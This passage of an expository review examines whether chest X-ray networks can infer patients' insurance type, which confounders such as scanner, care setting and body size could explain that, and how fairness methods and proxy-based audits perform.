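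The networks may instead recognise the equipment or the place of care. *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture Using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* reports that networks trained on 17,587 X-rays identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and could also predict 13 other details of the hospital process. If publicly insured patients more often have their X-rays in an emergency department or on a portable machine, a network could predict their insurance without learning anything about their bodies. Chen and colleagues made this easier by mixing frontal views in which the beam enters through the back, usually with the patient standing, with views in which it enters through the front, which are common for patients too ill to stand.

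Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that imaging settings affect how AI recognises race, and that adjusting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias.

Some of the "normal" X-rays may also show disease, because the automatic labels contain mistakes and cover only the listed conditions. The public insurance group probably has more of this unlabeled disease, since it includes disabled people on Medicare. Pyrros, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Racial/Ethnic Health Disparities Using Deep Learning From Frontal Chest Radiography*, set out to compare the vascular disease that a network detects on chest X-rays with the amount recorded in administrative codes, by race and socioeconomic status. A similar comparison could reveal unrecorded disease in the insurance groups. But missed lung disease is unlikely to be the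 whole explanation, because the top-left corner of a chest X-ray shows much of the shoulder and only part of a lung.

Body size could also help a network guess insurance if obesity is more common among publicly insured patients. In a group of 1,296 Michigan patients, Jabbour and colleagues could identify people with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more from X-rays with an AUC of 0.91. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, ruled out body size as the explanation for their networks' ability to predict race. BMI alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while image networks reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients of similar BMI. Chen and colleagues report no such check for insurance. The insurance signal they found is also much weaker than the one for race, so a modest difference in body size could account for more of it.

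| Explanation | Control in the insurance study | A stronger control |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and care setting | frontal views only | same scanner, view and department |
| Missed disease | only images labelled "no finding" | radiologists reread the X-rays, or patients have a clear CT scan |
| Body size | none | same BMI |
| Bodily effects of hardship | none | check whether a signal remains after all the controls above |

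The experiment most likely to separate these explanations would pair each publicly insured patient with a privately insured patient of the same sex, race and exact age. Researchers would train a network on the pairs, then add the stronger controls one at a time, retraining after each. If the AUC fell towards 0.5 once both patients in each pair had been scanned on the same machine, equipment would be the likely explanation. If it stayed well above 0.5 throughout, bodily effects of hardship would become more plausible. Each control would leave fewer pairs, so the experiment would probably need data from several hospitals.

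A simpler first test could check whether the number of pixels at each shade of grey predicts a patient's insurance, with no information about where the pixels are. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether race is detectable from the same counts in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*. If the counts also predicted insurance, the signal would be more likely to come from exposure settings or overall body density than from the shape of particular bones.

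### Whether diagnostic networks use the clues

A network can use traces of patients' insurance in medical images even when insurance is left out of the training data. Jabbour and colleagues created an extreme case by training a network on data in which pneumonia and Medicaid always went together, then testing it on 1,000 patients for whom the two were unrelated. The network was given no insurance records, but it diagnosed pneumonia less well than a network trained on data without this link. The link would be weaker in real data, so the experiment shows that the problem can happen but not how large it usually is.

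Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether insurance clues affect diagnosis. They assume the clues do, partly because earlier audits found that networks underdiagnose patients with public insurance. But those gaps could have other causes, including age. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared Medicare, Medicaid and privately insured patients using 117 chest X-ray models. Within hospitals, 59 of the models differed significantly between insurance groups in how well they ranked X-rays with a finding above those without it (measured by AUC). None did when the team compared only patients in the same age band. But with these smaller groups, the team could typically detect only AUC differences above about 0.11, so smaller gaps may remain.

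A more direct test is to change the attribute in the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to produce versions of an X-ray as if the same patient had, for example, a different race. On artificial data with known answers, the test caught 96.1% of biased models but also wrongly flagged 22.0% of fair ones. It would be difficult to use for insurance because the generator would have to learn how X-rays differ with patients' insurance. If it learned to change the apparent scanner or the patient's weight, the result would be hard to interpret.

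### Removing the clues

Developers can try to make a network ignore a patient's group, but the benefits may not last when the network moves to another hospital. The largest test is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by an MIT-led team separate from the one that linked the Boston records to area data. The team studied age, sex and race in chest X-rays, with smaller tests on skin and eye images, but did not study insurance or income.

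The preprint *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) describes 3,456 networks trained on MIMIC-CXR. Some used standard training. Others gave more weight to small or badly served groups, or used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to identify the patient's group from the first network's internal features and the first is trained to prevent this. With standard training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several of the other methods closed this gap with little loss of accuracy, at least on new images from Boston.

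The team then tested the networks on five other X-ray collections. Accuracy in Boston generally carried over to these collections, but fairness often did not. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, networks with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In 3 more, the gaps in Boston were only weakly related to those elsewhere. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a developer's fairness audit from another site.

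On average, choosing the network whose internal features revealed least about the patient's group led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest Boston gap, and adversarial training gave the smallest gaps of the methods tested. Data augmentation, which alters training images so that a network relies less on incidental details, may also help. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that it made race harder to detect and improved fairness.

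Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) later warned against trying to remove all information about group membership from a network's features. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, they prove that this causes errors when a disease is more common in one group, because the network must then flag the same share of patients in both groups. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other are sick, the two groups' error rates, counting both missed disease and false alarms, must add up to at least 20 percentage points.

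The same team tested partial removal on CheXpert. To make disease rates differ between the sexes, it dropped half of the women with fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) from the data. It then tried to remove information about patients' sex from the network's features, either across all patients or only among patients with the same diagnosis. The calibration gap in the table is the difference between women and men in how far the average predicted risk was from the true rate.

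| Training method | AUC for recovering sex | AUC for diagnosis | Gap in error rates | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.98 | 0.84 | 10 points | 1 point |
| Hide sex overall | 0.62 | 0.83 | 5 points | 10 points |
| Hide sex within each diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.83 | 2 points | 7 points |

Both methods made the error rates more equal but the risk scores less trustworthy, and neither removed all information about sex. Parikh and colleagues suggest that some of the benefits in earlier studies came from such partial removal. They recommend keeping only as much group information as is needed for accurate and fair prediction. This is compatible with the MIT-led team's results, which favoured networks that revealed less group information, though not necessarily none.

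Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, proposes a way to test whether removing age and sex from a network's features also removes signs of disease. Accuracy usually falls after the removal. The network may have been using age and sex as a shortcut, or ageing and disease may look alike. Sharma pairs sick and healthy patients of the same age and sex, so that neither attribute helps with the diagnosis, and repeats the removal. If accuracy still falls, the removal is taking out real signs of disease. On one set of eye images, removal lowered the AUC for glaucoma by up to 0.09, but the loss disappeared after matching on age. Across six models and four diagnostic tasks, no loss in the matched tests exceeded 0.005, the smallest the method could reliably detect.

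The same test could match sick and healthy patients on insurance type instead of age and sex. Both the test and adversarial training would need the patients' insurance records, so a developer who has never collected social data cannot use either method to deal with traces of social circumstances in the images.

### Why guessed insurance is a poor substitute for the record

Adleberg and colleagues suggested using their networks to fill in missing demographic data for large numbers of discharged patients, AuntMinnie reports. This may be reasonable for sex, but the AUC of 0.70 for insurance is too low for a fairness audit that compares patients by insurance.

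In a hypothetical group of 1,000 sick patients, 500 have public insurance and 500 have private insurance. A diagnostic model misses disease in 20% of the publicly insured patients and 10% of the privately insured ones. A second network predicts each patient's insurance type with an AUC of 0.70. If its scores follow a bell curve in each group, with equal widths, the best cut-off classifies about 64% of patients correctly.

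| | Guessed public | Guessed private |
|---|---|---|
| Really public | 322 | 178 |
| Really private | 178 | 322 |
| Disease missed | 82 | 68 |
| Miss rate | 16.4% | 13.6% |

The audit would measure a gap of 2.9 points instead of 10, only slightly better than the 2.4 points from census tracts in the earlier income example. It would need about 12 times as many patients as an audit with real insurance records. Keeping only the clearest cases would not reduce that number. Even among the tenth of patients the network rates most likely to have public insurance, about one in five would have private insurance. Comparing that tenth with the tenth rated most likely to have private insurance would measure a gap of 5.9 points but discard 80% of the patients, so the test set would have to be about 14 times as large as with real records.

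The guesses could also suggest a gap where none exists. Suppose the insurance network guesses "public" mostly when an image comes from a portable machine, and the diagnostic model performs poorly on those images. The diagnostic model would then miss more disease in the "guessed public" group, even if it performed equally well for patients with public and private insurance. An address-based proxy is less prone to this problem because it is not derived from the image that the diagnostic model reads.

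The 0.70 figure also comes only from X-rays labelled normal, whereas an audit of underdiagnosis needs X-rays from sick patients, whose insurance a network might predict more or less accurately. To check this, an auditor would need patients whose insurance is known, and could run the audit on those patients directly.

### What an image without identifiers still reveals

Removing names, numbers and dates from an X-ray does not remove the information about the patient in the image itself. Privacy rules such as HIPAA's Safe Harbor do not treat insurance type as an identifier, and predictions of it that are right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, reveal little about any one person. Sex and approximate age are much easier to predict from the image.

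Weak guesses are more useful to someone sorting many images. In the example above, half the patients have public insurance, but about 80% of those with the top tenth of scores do. A company that wanted to avoid publicly insured patients could use such a ranking without knowing anyone's insurance for certain. Withholding the insurance field from a public dataset makes this harder, but a company with insurance records from elsewhere could still train such a network.
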